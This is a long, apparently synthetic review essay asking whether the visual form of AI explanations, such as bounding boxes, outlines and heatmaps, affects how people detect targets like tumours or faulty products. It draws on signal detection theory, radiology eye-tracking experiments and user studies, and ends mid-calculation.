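# Bounding boxes, outlines and heatmaps: does the visual form of an AI explanation change how people use it in detection tasks?

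## What the highlights show and how their effect is measured

In a detection task, a person examines an image to decide whether it contains a particular target, and often where the target is. Radiologists look for tumours, airport screeners for weapons, and factory inspectors for faulty goods. Many of them work with AI systems that examine the same image and highlight the part that seems to matter. These highlights take a few standard forms. A bounding box is a rectangle around a region. An outline follows the region's border. A heatmap is an overlay whose colours show a value at each point, usually how relevant that point was to the system's answer.

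An AI system that finds a small tumour in a brain scan can highlight it for a radiologist in different forms. A bounding box is a thin red rectangle around the tumour, with some healthy tissue in the corners. An outline follows the tumour's edge. A heatmap covers the area in translucent colour, red in the middle and fading through yellow to blue. The question is whether the form of the highlight changes which targets people find or miss and how often they report one that isn't there, or whether only the highlight's accuracy and content matter.

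This is harder to test than it looks, because in practice the three displays tend to differ in more than form.

### Where highlights come from

A box usually comes from an object detector, a model that learns to locate objects from images in which their locations are marked. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) describes the output for each object as four coordinates that fix the rectangle and a probability for each class of object. Most detectors predict a large number of boxes, each with a confidence score, according to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). A threshold then removes most of them, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, so the user sees only the boxes that remain. Unless the designer displays the scores, a box that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one with a very high score. Detectors can also produce outlines. Mask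 R-CNN, one of the models that *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) surveys, adds a branch that marks the object pixel by pixel.

A heatmap typically starts from a classifier, which gives the whole image a label such as "tumour" but no location. An attribution method then works out how much each area contributed to that label. The result is a saliency map, which at this stage is a grid of numbers.

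The best-known attribution method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes how much the score for "tumour" would change if the values in a given feature map rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get one weight per map. It multiplies each feature map $A^k$ by its weight $\alpha_k$, adds the results and replaces every negative number with zero (the function ReLU does this last part):

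$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

$L$ is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so one cell spans 80 pixels on an image 1,120 pixels wide. The finished heatmap looks smooth because the values between cells are interpolated. The ReLU also sets areas that counted against "tumour" to zero, so a viewer can't tell them from areas that made no difference.

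An image classifier can locate objects surprisingly well even if it has never seen an annotated box, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed with Grad-CAM's predecessor in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. But the map highlights whatever helped the classifier choose the label, which may not be the whole object. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) still find this weakness in *Region-CAM*, where they note that the usual maps pick out the most distinctive part of an object, often fail to cover the rest and stray from its borders. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), the best of three attribution methods for brain tumours reached an average Dice score, which measures overlap with the true tumour, of 0.384 out of 1, even after the researchers had tuned the cut-off for each scan against the true tumour.

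A detector's box shows where the detector places the object, while a classifier's heatmap shows which areas raised the score. Detectors can also have saliency maps, so one image can show both. In an error that Padmanabhan and colleagues analyse, a detector labels a dog as a cat. The saliency map for that label highlights parts of the dog and a striped background pattern at the edges of its body, which the detector seems to have treated as a long tail. The box alone would not have revealed this possible cause.

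An experiment that compares a detector's box with a classifier's heatmap therefore varies both the content of the explanation and its visual form. If people do better with one, either difference could be the reason.

### From one saliency map to three displays

A comparison of boxes, outlines and heatmaps is cleaner when all three are drawn from the same saliency map. For example, one row of the map, running across a tumour, might have the scores 0, 2, 8, 5, 1, 0.

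To make a heatmap, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and divides every score by the largest one. The row becomes 0, 0.25, 1, 0.63, 0.13, 0. The software then converts each number to a colour and lays the result over the scan at a chosen transparency. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) uses much the same method, and in one version also sets values below 0.3 to zero to reduce noise, which would remove the cells at 0.25 and 0.13 in this example.

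The division removes information about the absolute strength of the evidence. A second scan with the scores 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 would produce the same picture, though every score is ten times smaller than in the first. Red marks the highest point in each image, so nearly every image has some red, even when the evidence is weak. A fixed scale avoids this. *Raising the Ceiling* (2026), which studies maps of where people look rather than AI explanations, measures each value against an even spread, so that flat maps look pale and viewers can compare images directly. A designer could do something similar with saliency maps.

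Whoever displays a heatmap also chooses its colour range. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes two settings, the minimum and maximum values between which the colours vary. Lowering the maximum enlarges the red patch and raising the minimum removes the fringe, although the underlying map stays the same. The colour also covers the tissue that the radiologist needs to judge. Partly for this reason, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used boxes in its experiments, although heatmaps are more common.

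To draw an outline, the software keeps only the cells above a threshold and draws a line around them. In the example row, three cells remain with a threshold at 20% of the maximum, two at 50% and one at 70%. The outline makes the remaining cells look equally important and leaves out the values of the rest.

The right threshold cannot be determined from the map. A well-known chest X-ray benchmark thresholds its maps at 60 and 180 on a scale from 0 to 255, and *CLARiTy* (2025) points out that these values are not calibrated to the model or the data, although accuracy is sensitive to them. In the brain-tumour work, the best threshold ranged from the 71st percentile of a scan's values to the 96th, so the best outline enclosed the top 29% of pixels in one scan and the top 4% in another. A single percentile threshold would make some tumours look much too large or others much too small.

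An outline explanation can have several lines at different levels, like the height lines on a hiking map, each coloured by its value. *Graphical Perception* includes contours of this kind. They keep some of the gradation that a single line loses, so an outline doesn't have to be binary (shown or not shown). Whether people benefit from graded evidence is therefore a separate question from whether they benefit from a shape.

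To make a box, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the region that passed the threshold. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the maximum and boxed the largest connected region. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same at 15%. The box does not show the region's shape, and this rule leaves out smaller separate regions, so a second tumour on the other side of the brain gets no box. The chest X-ray benchmark instead boxes every isolated region. A box also includes areas that did not score highly, because a round patch fills only about 79% of its tightest square and a thin diagonal one fills far less.

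The outline can be computed from the heatmap and the box from the outline, but neither step can be reversed.

### Five ways to be right or wrong

A system can also help without a highlight, by indicating that the image contains a target and leaving the person to find it. Researchers call this an indirect cue. Boxes, outlines and heatmaps are direct cues, because they show where the target is.

In experiments by Müller and colleagues, participants checked photographs of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A message always told them whether a simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. A system that both classifies moulds and marks faults has five possible outcomes, and the researchers fixed how often each occurred.

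| Outcome | Target in the image? | System's verdict | Highlight | Trials out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Target | On the target | 42 |
| Correct rejection | No | No target | None | 21 |
| Miss | Yes | No target | None | 9 |
| False alarm | No | Target | On an empty area | 9 |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Target | On an empty area, target elsewhere | 9 |

Only direct cues, which mark a location, can produce misplaced highlights. A system that only labels a mould "faulty" is right if the mould is faulty, but one that also marks the fault can mark the wrong place. This can happen because the attribution method highlights the wrong area for a correct classification, or because the system is designed to detect one kind of target and the image contains another. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*,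 study the second case at airports, where an explosives detector puts a red frame around something harmless while a gun or a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. They call this a miscue.

The table sorts the outcomes by the correct answer, which the person viewing the image doesn't know. To that person, a miss and a correct rejection look the same because neither image has a highlight. A false alarm and a misplaced highlight also look the same until the person searches the rest of the image. A main task of experiments on highlights is to find out whether people do this search.

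### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In the table, "miss" and "false alarm" refer to the system's errors. People make the same two errors, and the standard measures are based on people's responses. The hit rate is the share of images with a target in which a person reports one. The false alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the person reports one.

A highlight that raises the hit rate sounds like a success, but the hit rate can rise for two quite different reasons. People may have become better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Or they may have become readier to say "tumour" about everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. In the version that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, each image gives the person some inner impression of evidence, stronger on average when a target is present but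 noisy in both cases. The person says yes whenever the impression exceeds a certain level, the criterion. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression with a target and without one, in units of standard deviation. The measure c gives the criterion's position relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

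$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A negative c means the person is biased towards answering yes.

Suppose a radiologist without AI finds 80% of tumours and wrongly reports tumours in 20% of healthy scans. Then d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and c is 0. With highlights, the same radiologist finds 90% of tumours and wrongly reports them in 34% of healthy scans. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.34) is about −0.41, d′ is about 1.69 and c is about −0.43. The radiologist finds more tumours but is no better at telling them from healthy tissue. Asking the radiologist to report tumours on weaker evidence, without AI, could have had the same effect. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 20% while hits rose to 90%, d′ would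 have been about 2.12, a real gain in discrimination.

Whether the shift is bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare the target is. If these rates carried over to a thousand scans containing ten tumours, people using the highlights would find nine tumours instead of eight, but would make about 139 more false reports. That may be a good trade for some diseases, but it is different from seeing better, and the hit rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of research on sustained attention in *Beyond detection rate*.

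Percent correct depends on people's bias towards answering yes or no as well as on their sensitivity (d′). Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people with the same d′ of 2.0, one of whom scores 84% and the other 74% because of a strong bias towards yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations in a word-puzzle task lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed to say yes, while d′ showed no significant difference between conditions.

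Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the two distributions of evidence are normal and equally wide, and they regard equal width as particularly doubtful. Testing it requires people to rate how sure they are, because yes/no answers aren't enough. If someone spots the fault in all nine trials of one kind, their hit rate is 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to enter 8.5 out of 9 instead. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that when false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter criterion becomes indistinguishable from worse discrimination.

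For highlights, though, averaging is probably the bigger problem. Suppose an imaginary inspector finds 48 of the 60 faulty moulds in the table unaided, or 80%. With boxes, the inspector finds 41 of the 42 faults that the system marked correctly, 6 of the 9 it missed and 5 of the 9 it marked in the wrong place. The overall hit rate rises to 87%, but only a breakdown by outcome would show that it fell to 61% on the 18 moulds where the system was wrong.

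Even the breakdown can be misleading, because a yes/no answer doesn't record what the person saw. When a faulty item has a misplaced highlight, an inspector who simply agrees with the message "faulty" scores a hit without noticing the fault. Müller and colleagues tracked eye movements partly for this reason.

Researchers disagree about how changing only the form of the highlight will affect these measurements. One view is that form directs where people look. In older radiology work cited by Müller and colleagues, full circles helped readers find tumours inside the marked area but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. Another view is that form matters little compared with the system's accuracy and the task. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) supports this view, finding that factors related to the explanation had surprisingly little impact across 68 user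 studies. A third view, which underlies *Graphical Perception*, is that form changes how people interpret the explanation, so the same saliency map can leave a different impression when shown as a mask, contours or a heatmap.

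## The view that the shape of a highlight changes what people see

The perceptual case for shape starts from the finding that radiologists often look straight at the tumours they miss. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, recount earlier eye-tracking work in which radiologists had looked long and directly at about 65% of the tumours they missed. Their gaze rested on a region with a missed tumour for 2.44 seconds on average, nearly as long as on a region with a tumour they reported (2.76 seconds) and far longer than on a healthy one (0.51 seconds). They had looked at these missed tumours without recognising them. A chest X-ray flattens the body into overlapping translucent layers, and a blood vessel seen end-on can look much like a small tumour.

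If the main difficulty is recognizing the target, people may miss it even when they know where to look. On this view, a closed line around a patch of the image helps by separating it from the surrounding detail, which would otherwise compete for attention. A line that encloses the patch should therefore work better than a mark that only points to it, even for someone who already knows the location.

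The group first circled the places where radiologists had looked for more than a second, then let them look again. The circles raised correct reports of tumours by 20% and cut false ones by 27%, compared with a second look without circles. Improving both was unusual. In earlier research, hints such as the patient's symptoms had sometimes raised the hit rate, but the false alarm rate usually rose too, which looks more like a lower criterion than better discrimination. In a replication without eye tracking, the researchers circled likely locations, and performance still improved by 21%.

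### Circling a place that people already know

The 1993 experiments tested the effect of the circle separately from the effect of knowing where to look. Radiology residents first saw a grey screen on which two short horizontal lines marked the top and bottom of a small region. They fixed their eyes on that region and pressed a button. A chest X-ray then appeared for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, followed by a noise pattern that cut off further visual processing. The X-ray had a thin black circle around the region in one condition and no mark in the other. The residents then rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the region contained a tumour.

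Half of the 40 X-rays contained a faint simulated tumour, and the circle appeared around healthy tissue as often as around a tumour. It therefore didn't indicate whether a tumour was present, and the two lines had already shown the location, so any effect of the circle has to come from the mark itself. AI highlights also carry information, since a box usually means that the system has found something.

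Krupinski and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (Az), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen tumour image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An Az of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like d′, Az is meant to be independent of the criterion.

Five residents took part in the first experiment. When they searched the whole X-ray for 15 seconds without any cue, their Az was 0.502, about what guessing would give. With the two lines beforehand it was 0.608, and with the lines and the circle it was 0.767, so the circle added more than the location did.

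The short viewing time doesn't explain why the circle helped the residents. In the second experiment, four other residents saw the images for either 200 or 2,000 milliseconds. The extra time raised Az by only about 0.03 in either condition, which was not a significant difference, and the circle still helped. Two seconds is plenty of time to inspect a small region when its location is known.

The third experiment recorded the eye movements of the four residents, who had up to 15 seconds but usually stopped after about five. With a circle, their fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one point) covered 18% of the region instead of 24%, and the share that landed directly on the tumour rose from 8% to 15%. On average, fixations fell slightly closer to the tumour's centre, at 1.75 degrees of visual angle instead of 1.95, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

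### What happens outside the circle

If the circle works by making people ignore the surroundings, removing the surroundings should work too. In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced half or three quarters of the image content outside the region with plain grey. Ten residents saw each version with and without a circle. The d′ values below are approximate because they come from applying the formula in the previous section to the group's average rates.

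| Mark on the X-ray | Surroundings left | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 59% | 43% | 0.40 |
| None | 50% | 57% | 38% | 0.48 |
| None | 25% | 61% | 29% | 0.83 |
| Circle | 100% | 72% | 30% | 1.11 |
| Circle | 50% | 70% | 33% | 0.96 |
| Circle | 25% | 70% | 32% | 0.99 |

Removing the surroundings made no significant difference to performance when there was a circle, but improved it when there was not. The improvement brought performance close to the level with a circle, although a significant gap remained. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that the circle makes people ignore what lies outside it.

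The results only partly support this account. Removing the surroundings lowered the false alarm rate from 43% to 29%, about the same as with a circle, but the hit rate stayed near 60%. Only the circle raised it above 70%. Shutting out competing detail can therefore explain the fall in false alarms, but something else probably raised the hit rate. Steadier eye movements can't be the cause, because the images disappeared before the eyes could move.

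Without a circle, the residents had to remember where the region ended, so they may have answered "tumour" because of a suspicious vessel just outside it. This could explain some of the false alarms even if the circle didn't change what the residents saw, but it doesn't explain the hit rate. Such mistakes should add "tumour" answers on all images, including those with tumours, and so raise the hit rate when there is no circle, but the hit rate was lower without one.

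In the last experiment, half of the images had an additional tumour just outside the region. Four new residents judged the region and the ring of tissue around it separately. In the region, the circle raised the hit rate from 59% to 81%, while the false alarm rate fell from 44% to 36%. In the ring, the hit rate fell from 35% to 18% and the false alarm rate barely changed. With 20 tumours in the ring and four residents, this is a drop from roughly 28 finds to 14 out of 80. The residents knew that the ring mattered and that tumours were as likely there as in the region.

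The residents missed more outer tumours whether or not they had reported one inside, so they weren't just stopping after their first find. But the evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The drop in hits was significant when the researchers pooled all the answers, but the drop in Az, from 0.621 to 0.560, was not significant across the four residents. The residents also had only 200 milliseconds to look, with their eyes on the inner region, so they could see the outer tumours only in peripheral vision.

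### Whether the line has to be closed

These five experiments compare marking an image with a circle to leaving it unmarked, rather than comparing one shape to another. The same researchers compared shapes in a companion paper published in *Investigative Radiology* in 1993. According to their summary, the same people judged the same image locations with different marks, and only a complete circle brought a dramatic improvement. Less complete marks, such as a dashed circle, tended to raise the hit rate but led to more false alarms than the complete circle.

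This is the most direct support in the older work for the view, since only the mark differed, not its location. It also suggests that a broken line mostly makes people more willing to say "tumour", while a closed line helps them tell tumours from healthy tissue.

The companion paper is also the older work behind Müller and colleagues' claim that full circles, compared with dashed circles and two vertical bars, help inside the marked area and hurt outside it. The claim about harm outside the area calls for some caution, because *Perceptual enhancement* reports such harm only relative to no mark, and Krupinski and colleagues' own summary of the companion paper doesn't mention full circles doing more harm than dashed ones.

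### From circles to boxes, outlines and heatmaps

Krupinski (1994), in *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition in chest radiographs*, proposes that the circle helps in three ways. It isolates the region, which makes it easier to pick out the tumour's features and combine them into one object. It reduces distraction from the anatomy outside. It also steadies the eyes, so more fixations land on the tumour and fewer scatter around it. Krupinski did not test boxes, tight outlines or heatmaps, so what follows about them is inference.

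A box and an outline are both closed lines, so both should isolate a region and shut out the rest. A tight outline excludes more, which might make it more helpful, but it also runs along the tumour's edge, which is part of what a radiologist has to judge. The circle experiments don't show whether a tighter line would have helped more or less, because the circle they used was closer to a generous bounding box than to an outline. It was 5 degrees across and the tumours were between 0.65 and 1.64 degrees, so a tumour filled only 2% to 11% of the circle's area.

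A heatmap has no clear border, so it should isolate the region less well. But if it covers the whole image, its blue areas may partly hide the surroundings, much as the grey did in the fourth experiment. That might reduce false alarms but make anything in the blue areas harder to find.

The red centre of a heatmap could also help keep the eyes steady, perhaps better than a box, which has no marked centre. But the peak would have to be on the tumour. The X-rays in the 1993 experiments were about 20 degrees wide, so each cell of a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map would be about 1.4 degrees wide. That is about twice the width of the smallest tumours, so the peak could easily be beside the tumour instead.

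A heatmap's colour also lowers the contrast of the tissue beneath it. To lay a colour over an image, software usually mixes the two. If $I$ is the brightness of the image at some point, $C$ the brightness of the overlay and $\alpha$ the overlay's opacity, the result is

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha C$$

A uniform overlay of opacity $\alpha$ multiplies the difference between two neighbouring points by $1-\alpha$. A tumour that is 10 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it is only 6 levels brighter under an overlay of 40% opacity. A non-uniform overlay also adds differences unrelated to the tissue. For example, a red spot fading to yellow adds a round blob of its own. This hardly matters for an obvious tumour, but the tumours in the 1993 experiments had little contrast to lose, because the researchers chose ones that readers detect less than half the time. A line hides only the pixels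 beneath it, and the line of the black circle was two pixels wide.

A heatmap could therefore draw the eye to a tumour but also make the tumour harder to recognise. Which effect is larger depends on the heatmap's opacity and the image. Researchers have since compared outlines with heatmaps directly on chest X-rays.

### Arrows, maps and pictures

Experiments outside radiology compare more kinds of cue, but the cues tend to differ in the information they give as well as in their form. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) seated people in a room with 32 objects made of toy bricks and asked them to find a particular one. An augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view, provided one of three aids: an arrow pointing towards the target, a small map of the room with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. The aids were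 always correct.

The 24 people in the analysis took 10.2 seconds on average without help, 9.2 with the picture, 6.7 with the map and 4.9 with the arrow. They chose the wrong object in 18.8% of searches without help and in 7.3% with the arrow.

Someone who checks 32 objects one by one finds the target after about 16 on average, so the arrow's saving of 5.3 seconds is a third of a second per object. People saved time because they could skip most of the search. Any clear mark of the target's location should save this time, whatever its shape. The residents in the circle experiments had no search to skip, so they must have benefited for a different reason.

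Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, repeated the comparison with 48 objects and 56 people. For half the people, the cue was wrong in 17% of searches. In those searches it indicated a lookalike when the target was absent, so the right answer was "not present". With the arrow, accuracy fell from 89% when the cue was correct to 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, it fell from 80% to 43%. Each person saw only two wrong cues of each kind, but the gap between arrow and picture was very large.

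This gap should not be attributed to form alone, because the arrow and the picture also give different information. The arrow gives a location without showing what the target looks like, which is all the picture shows. The picture also stayed in view, so people could compare it with the object in front of them instead of relying on memory.

The arrow and the map make a fairer comparison, because both give the location. People were about two seconds faster with the arrow, probably because they didn't have to translate a view from above into the room in front of them. But when the cue was wrong, they did almost equally badly with both. Form affected speed here, but how often people followed a wrong cue depended on the kind of information it gave. This doesn't fit well with the expectation that the most effective form is also the most dangerous.

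The headset experiments also offer some evidence on the effect of covering the scene. In the 2022 experiment, the aids appeared either in the centre of view or about 15 degrees lower. People found the target 2.2 seconds faster when the picture was in the centre. Centring the map, the most detailed overlay, did not make them faster, which Warden and colleagues attribute to clutter in front of the scene. They also cite earlier research in which overlaid images made small unmarked targets harder to detect. But in the 2023 experiment, which used a smaller map, the position of the aid had no overall effect. Clutter therefore seems to hinder search, though only slightly in these experiments. None of them tested a translucent colour over the target itself.

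### Whether the effect survives free viewing

A radiologist using an AI system can look at an image for as long as necessary, zoom in and look away from the box. Experiments that briefly flash images with circles around faint tumours may therefore reveal little about how radiologists use these systems.

The objection about brief viewing is easier to answer, because the circle still helped at two seconds, it changed eye movements over about five, and the earliest circle experiments gave radiologists a second look at images they had already searched. A more serious difference is that the residents in the 1993 experiments knew which region to judge. A radiologist reading freely has to decide how far to search beyond the highlight, and can make up for any narrowing of attention by continuing to search.

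Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested free reading by having three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, once with simulated AI boxes and once without. Of the 120 images with a tumour-like lesion, 96 had a correct box. On these, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer, which fits the idea that a closed shape draws and holds the gaze. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, when it should have covered less if the box had kept their attention inside it.

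This looks like good evidence that the results of the circle experiments don't simply carry over, but the order of the sessions weakens it. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. By then they had already read the whole set once, and that practice could by itself have made them faster and less thorough.

Other studies found the narrowing expected from the circle experiments. In a 2025 mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions, looked at less of the breast and were more accurate. In the chocolate experiments, people with boxes spent less time searching the rest of the mould. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) describes another experiment in which highlights improved detection at the marked places, worsened it elsewhere and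 narrowed the area people searched. Narrowing therefore also occurs outside flashed displays, but not always.

The effect of boxes may also depend on the person. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, the simulated AI left 12 lesions unmarked in the session with boxes. The fastest of the three radiologists found only 2 of them in that session, compared with 8 in the session without boxes, while the other two found slightly more with boxes. With three readers and 12 images, this is only weak evidence, but an average over such readers would hide the fastest one's large drop.

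The size and surroundings of the target are harder to dismiss than the viewing time. If a closed line works by excluding lookalikes, it should help most with a small target in a cluttered image, such as a lung tumour among blood vessels or a knife in a full suitcase. It should help less with a large hazy area of pneumonia, or with a chocolate mould in which every visible irregularity is a fault. Krupinski expected the benefit to extend to other radiological search tasks, but the mechanisms in the 1994 paper suggest it would be much smaller where there are few lookalikes.

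## The view that accuracy and task matter far more than shape

A sceptic can accept the circle experiments and still doubt that choosing between a box and a heatmap matters much. AI highlights mostly help by showing people where something is, which the residents in those experiments already knew. A box, an outline and a red patch over the same tumour all show the same place, so any of them should help if that place is right and the person needs to know it, and none of them will otherwise. A hospital that can pay for either a better detector or a better-looking overlay should therefore buy the detector.

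On this view, the task determines whether a highlight can help at all, and accuracy determines how much it helps. The evidence for the first claim is broad but indirect, and the second is based on fewer experiments.

### What 68 studies found

Müller's 2024 review mainly supports the claim about tasks. Müller searched four databases for experiments where people used saliency maps from real neural networks, and kept the 68 studies, from 52 publications, that measured performance, such as accuracy or speed, rather than trust or preference. Müller excluded simulated explanations because people can't easily imitate a network's output, but set no minimum standard for study quality. Only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

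Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Maps helped in 55% of these, did harm in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies found different effects on different measures. They don't show how large the effects were. If maps helped but each study had only a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, about half the studies would still report no effect.

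The pattern became clearer when Müller sorted the studies by task. In some, people had to understand the AI, for example by predicting its answer or noticing that it relied on something irrelevant. Maps helped most consistently with finding such biases. In others, people had to classify images themselves, and maps seldom helped, whether the task involved everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. The main exception was training, where maps taught people which features separate two categories.

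Small changes in what people had to work out could decide whether maps helped. In three experiments that Müller describes, people all had to predict the AI's answer. Maps helped when the AI had a bias and when it correctly told two similar kinds of leaves apart. They didn't help when it kept confusing two similar species of foxes, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

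The same limit applies to guessing someone's age from a photograph, where maps didn't improve people's guesses. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles, which a sharper outline around the wrinkles wouldn't have helped them do.

The AI's accuracy mattered too. When people classified images, maps helped only if the AI's answer was correct. In one medical experiment, maps helped doctors diagnose a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. The maps may simply have lowered the doctors' threshold for diagnosing it.

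Only two of the review's 68 studies varied how the map was drawn. One, on bone fractures, found that colour and detail each affected radiologists' accuracy, but only at a certain level of expertise. In the other, by Yang and colleagues (2021), people did equally well with a heatmap and with a blur display, which typically keeps the important areas sharp and blurs the rest. But their task was to predict the AI's answer, not to find anything. They only needed to know which area was important, and both displays showed it, so a colour that hides a faint tumour would do no harm in such a task.

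Most of the evidence for Müller's conclusion that such factors matter little is therefore about how the map was computed or how good it was. Even that evidence is mixed. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a saliency map, 47% found a difference between versions, 24% found none, and the rest didn't compare them.

The conclusion about tasks also rests on a weaker comparison. Individual studies rarely included more than one task, so Müller had to compare experiments that also differed in their images, participants and AI systems. None of the evidence comes from an experiment in which the same people did several tasks with several forms of highlight.

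Distorting the maps so that they highlighted irrelevant areas usually made little difference to performance. In the age experiment, people guessed about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. This is also a problem for the sceptic, because if null results like Yang and colleagues' show that shape is unimportant, these should show that the location of the highlight is unimportant too, which a sceptic doesn't want to conclude. Müller's own explanation is better: when people don't need the map for the task, its quality can't matter much.

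### Boxes in slightly the wrong place

An experiment on counting gives more direct evidence about accuracy. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked online workers to count the animals in photographs of aquariums. Each person saw 10 of the 30 photographs, and each of the seven conditions had about 36 people. The researchers placed the red boxes themselves instead of using a real detector, so they could introduce one kind of error at a time. The full results are in de Witte's master's thesis of the same title (2023).

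In one condition they moved every box until its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box was 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes have area $A$ and share area $S$, then

$$\frac{S}{2A - S} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad S = \tfrac{2}{3}A$$

Each moved box therefore still covered two thirds of the correct area. In one other condition the researchers doubled the number of boxes by adding spurious ones at random places, and in another they removed half of the correct boxes. Two more conditions replaced the boxes with small dots, placed at the centres of the correct boxes in one and moved by a similar amount in the other.

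| Display | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 3.7 | 18.6 | not measured |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Moved boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Spurious boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Moved dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

Adding or removing boxes made people less accurate and less trusting, but moving the boxes had neither effect. De Witte and colleagues conclude that developers of systems for human users should care more about finding the right objects than about drawing tight borders. That fits the sceptical view, since a tight border is most of what an outline adds to a box.

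This null result is also fairly precise. With about 360 answers per condition, a rough 95% interval for the effect of moving the boxes runs from a decrease in error of 0.55 animals per photograph to an increase of 0.15. The interval would be somewhat wider if it accounted for each person giving ten answers, but a large loss of accuracy seems unlikely.

Moving the boxes did slow people down, though, by over 12 seconds per photograph, perhaps because they had to work out which animal each box belonged to. A radiologist with hundreds of images to read would notice the delay.

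The counting task also makes location errors look less important than they would be in other tasks. If the boxes are slightly out of place, someone can still get the right answer by counting them without looking at the fish, but extra or missing boxes change the count. A box that covers two thirds of the correct area is also a much smaller error than a misplaced highlight.

The results for dots count against the sceptic. The average error was 0.74 with correct dots and 1.53 with correct boxes, and people took about the same time with each. Switching from boxes to dots therefore reduced the error by 0.79, slightly more than the 0.69 that removing half of the boxes added. Changing the form of the highlight mattered about as much as a very large change in the system's accuracy.

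The researchers attribute the gain from dots to reduced clutter. Where boxes overlap, their lines form new rectangles that people may count by mistake. This should matter in a crowded image, such as a photograph of a shoal of fish, but hardly at all in a scan with one tumour. Extra information can't explain the gain, because a dot contains less information than a box, which also shows the animal's size.

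Whether dots or boxes are more resilient to errors of location depends on the measure. De Witte and colleagues also consider dots more resilient, and people were about 11 seconds faster with moved dots than with moved boxes. But moving the dots roughly doubled the counting error, while moving the boxes didn't increase it.

### The same evidence in a different format

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested whether the way an automated aid shows the strength of its evidence changes how much people depend on it. People decided whether an image of random dots contained more blue or more orange ones, either alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its answer along with an estimate of the strength of the evidence.

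In the first two experiments, this estimate was a raw value, a confidence rating or a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be under one answer than under the other. In the third, the aid expressed its confidence in words, either alone or with a visual display. People performed similarly with all of these formats, and well below the statistical ideal.

A worked example shows how much they could lose. An unbiased aid that is right 93% of the time has a d′ of about 2.95. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1.5, which means about 77% correct without help. If the two make independent errors and the person weights both sources ideally, their combined discriminability is

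$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{2.95^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.31$$

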